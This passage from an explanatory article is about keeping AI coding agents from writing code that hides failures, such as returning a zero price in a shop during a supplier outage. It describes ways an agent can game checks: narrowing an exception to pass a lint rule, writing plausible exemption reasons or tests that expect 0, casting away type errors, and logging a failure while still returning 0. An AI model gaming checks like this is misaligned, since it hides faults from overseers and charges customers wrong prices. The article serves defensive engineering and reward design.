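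A static rule searches the code for a pattern without running it, as Parris's scanner does. It can block a change that breaks the rule, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. Sharma's system, ContextCov, converts a project's written instructions into such checks and returns each violation to the agent with the file and line number so the agent can correct it. On 300 repair tasks, this raised compliance to 88.3%. The result shows that enforcement works better than a prompt for rules in general, but Sharma did not report a separate figure for exception handlers.

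Suppose the shop adopts one rule, which flags any handler that catches *Exception*, or names no type, and doesn't raise an exception again.

| Code | Flagged | Hides a failure |
|---|---|---|
| `except Exception: return 0` | Yes | Yes |
| `except Exception: pass` in the nightly update | Yes | Yes |
| `except SupplierUnavailable: return 0` | No | Yes |
| `reply.get("price", 0)` | No | Yes |
| A random price, with no call to the supplier | No | Yes |
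| Leaving out the recommendations panel after any error | Yes | No, if the shop chose this |
| A last-resort handler that shows an error page and alerts staff | Yes | No |

The last two rows are false alarms. The shop could exempt a handler if the programmer writes a reason beside it, which also records that somebody made the decision. An agent can write a plausible reason too, so a person should approve each one. Accepting any handler that writes to the log would remove some false alarms, but it would also let through a handler that logs a warning and returns 0.

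The third row is a likely result of sending violations back to an agent. The agent can satisfy the rule by naming a narrower exception, but customers still get a price of 0 during an outage. Extending the rule to every handler that returns a constant would catch this, but it would also flag more legitimate defaults.

Older evidence suggests that simple rules are still worthwhile. In a 2014 study of catastrophic failures in distributed systems, Yuan and colleagues built a static checker for badly written error handlers and estimated that fixing the faults it reported would have prevented over 30% of the failures. An existing project may contain hundreds of broad handlers, so the shop could start by applying the rule only to new changes, which ContextCov also supports.

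A faulty check can create false confidence. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of their automatically written checks and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular filename, as the whole requirement. Of all their accepted checks, 62.3% returned a pass for a commit that touched no relevant file, so the researchers had to filter out such commits. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark with 823 automated project rules, avoids this by returning "inapplicable" when a check finds nothing to examine. A linter that can't read a file should likewise report an error instead of a pass.

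### Tests that make the supplier fail

A test can catch a fallback that no static rule recognises, because it checks what the function does. The simplest such test is the outage test described earlier, which *get_price* passes only if it raises *SupplierUnavailable*.

An outage is only one way for a supplier to fail. The service may also respond with something that isn't a usable price:

```python
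@pytest.mark.parametrize("reply", [
    {"unit_price": 12.50},
    {"price": None},
    {"price": "12.50"},
    {"price": -1},
])
def test_bad_reply(reply):
    supplier.fetch = Mock(return_value=reply)
    with pytest.raises(BadSupplierReply):
        get_price("A17")
```

This runs the test once for each of the four replies. Both versions of *get_price* fail all four times. The short version raises an exception for the renamed field, but it is Python's general error for a missing key, not the one the test names. It is worth naming the exception because a test that accepted any exception would also pass if *get_price* contained a misspelled variable.

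This version passes:

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    reply = supplier.fetch(product_id)
    price = reply.get("price")
    if not isinstance(price, (int, float)) or price < 0:
        raise BadSupplierReply(product_id, reply)
    return price
```

| Supplier's behaviour | Longer version | Short version | Checked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Returns 0 | Raises an exception | Raises an exception |
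| Renamed price field | Returns 0 | Raises an exception | Raises an exception |
| Empty price | Returns None | Returns None | Raises an exception |
| Price sent as text | Returns the text | Returns the text | Raises an exception |
| Price of −1 | Returns −1 | Returns −1 | Raises an exception |

The checkout needs a test too, since it could catch the new exception and substitute its own 0. The test should try to place an order while the supplier is offline, then confirm that the database contains no new order. If the shop honours prices up to an hour old, it should test both sides of the limit. A price saved 59 minutes ago should come back marked as stale, and one saved 61 minutes ago should cause an exception.

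Someone other than the agent that wrote the function should decide what these tests expect, or the agent may write a test that requires 0. It also helps to put `return 0` back into the function and confirm that the outage test fails, following Wu's recommendation that guards be "proven by sabotage".

Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of error-handling code could easily have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures they studied. They made this estimate in hindsight, for software that people wrote, but it concerns the same kind of neglected code. Such tests cover only the failures that somebody thinks to simulate, so all five tests would still pass if the supplier switched from pounds to euros.

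### Types and labels for substitute values

Where the shop does want a fallback, it can mark old prices with `stale=True`, as the earlier stale-price function does, but a programmer can forget to look at the mark. Separate types are harder to ignore:

```python
def get_price(product_id) -> LivePrice | StalePrice: ...

def charge(customer, price: LivePrice): ...

charge(customer, get_price("A17"))
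```

The first line declares that *get_price* may return either type, and the second declares that *charge* accepts only a live price. A type checker, which compares such declarations before the program runs, rejects the last line. The programmer then has to write code that handles the stale case, perhaps by asking the customer to wait.

Python doesn't enforce these declarations, so the shop has to run the type checker on every change. An agent can also suppress a type error by declaring that a value has a different type, so OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex instructs the model to avoid unnecessary conversions of this kind. Types keep a caller from confusing correctly labeled values, but no type checker can stop a handler from labeling a placeholder zero as a live price by returning `LivePrice(0)`.

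The shop should store the label with the value. If each order records whether its price was live, stale or sample data, the shop can find every affected order with one search. The live database can also reject any record labelled as sample data.

A label is less reliable when the next reader is a language model. Dip and colleagues found this with warnings on bad counts. When the harness decided what to do with the count, the result depended much less on which model was used. So if a shop isn't willing to sell at an old price, a shopping assistant should receive no price.

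### Counting fallbacks and setting alarms

An approved fallback can still hide a fault for weeks, so the program should count each use and alert somebody when the count rises. If the threshold is too low, normal variation will set off the alarm. Suppose the shop makes 2,000 price requests an hour, or about 167 every five minutes, and 2% of them normally use a saved price because of a timeout. An alarm that goes off when more than 5% of the requests in five minutes use the fallback would be triggered by nine such requests. If the timeouts are independent, this would happen by chance about twice a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

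With a threshold of 10%, chance alone would almost never set off the alarm. A complete outage would still trigger it within about five minutes, after about 167 requests instead of the 2,000 in a full hour. But the steady 2% that produced 200 wrong orders a day in the earlier example would not reach either threshold. The shop needs a daily total to detect it.

A counter records only the fallbacks that somebody connected to it, so it misses any handler that an agent added without asking. One remedy is to put the fallback and its counter in a shared function and use a static analysis rule to flag fallbacks that don't go through it.

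Placeholder data needs another kind of alarm because the code may never contact the supplier, so there may be no error to detect. The shop can compare the number of prices it displays with the number it received from the supplier or read from its saved copies. If it displayed 10,000 prices but none came from either source, they came from somewhere else.

The alert can fail silently too. A count of zero may mean that no request used the fallback or that the counter is broken. Staff can check which by taking a test copy of the supplier's service offline once a month and confirming that the alert arrives.

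### Rewards that include failing services

The methods so far correct a habit the model already has. If test-based reward contributes to that habit, a developer could instead change the training tasks to run each solution twice, once with a working supplier and once with a failing one. The model would earn the reward only if its function returned the right price in the first run and raised the right error in the second. The longer *get_price* would fail the second run, and a function that always raised an error would fail the first.

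A model trained only on such tasks might learn to raise errors everywhere, even in a recommendations panel that should disappear quietly when it fails. Some tasks should therefore specify a fallback and require the program to use it, label it and count each use. Task descriptions should also state what the program should do in an outage, because otherwise the reward would depend on whether the model guessed correctly.

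Ouatiti and colleagues suggest a related change for logging, which they did not test. Static analysis tools would supply part of the reward and penalise code paths that leave no record. This would probably reduce the number of empty handlers, but a model could earn that reward by logging every failure and still returning 0. A reward based on static rules against broad handlers has a similar weakness, since `except SupplierUnavailable: return 0` would satisfy them. Running the code against a failing supplier avoids both problems, because the reward then depends on what the caller receives.
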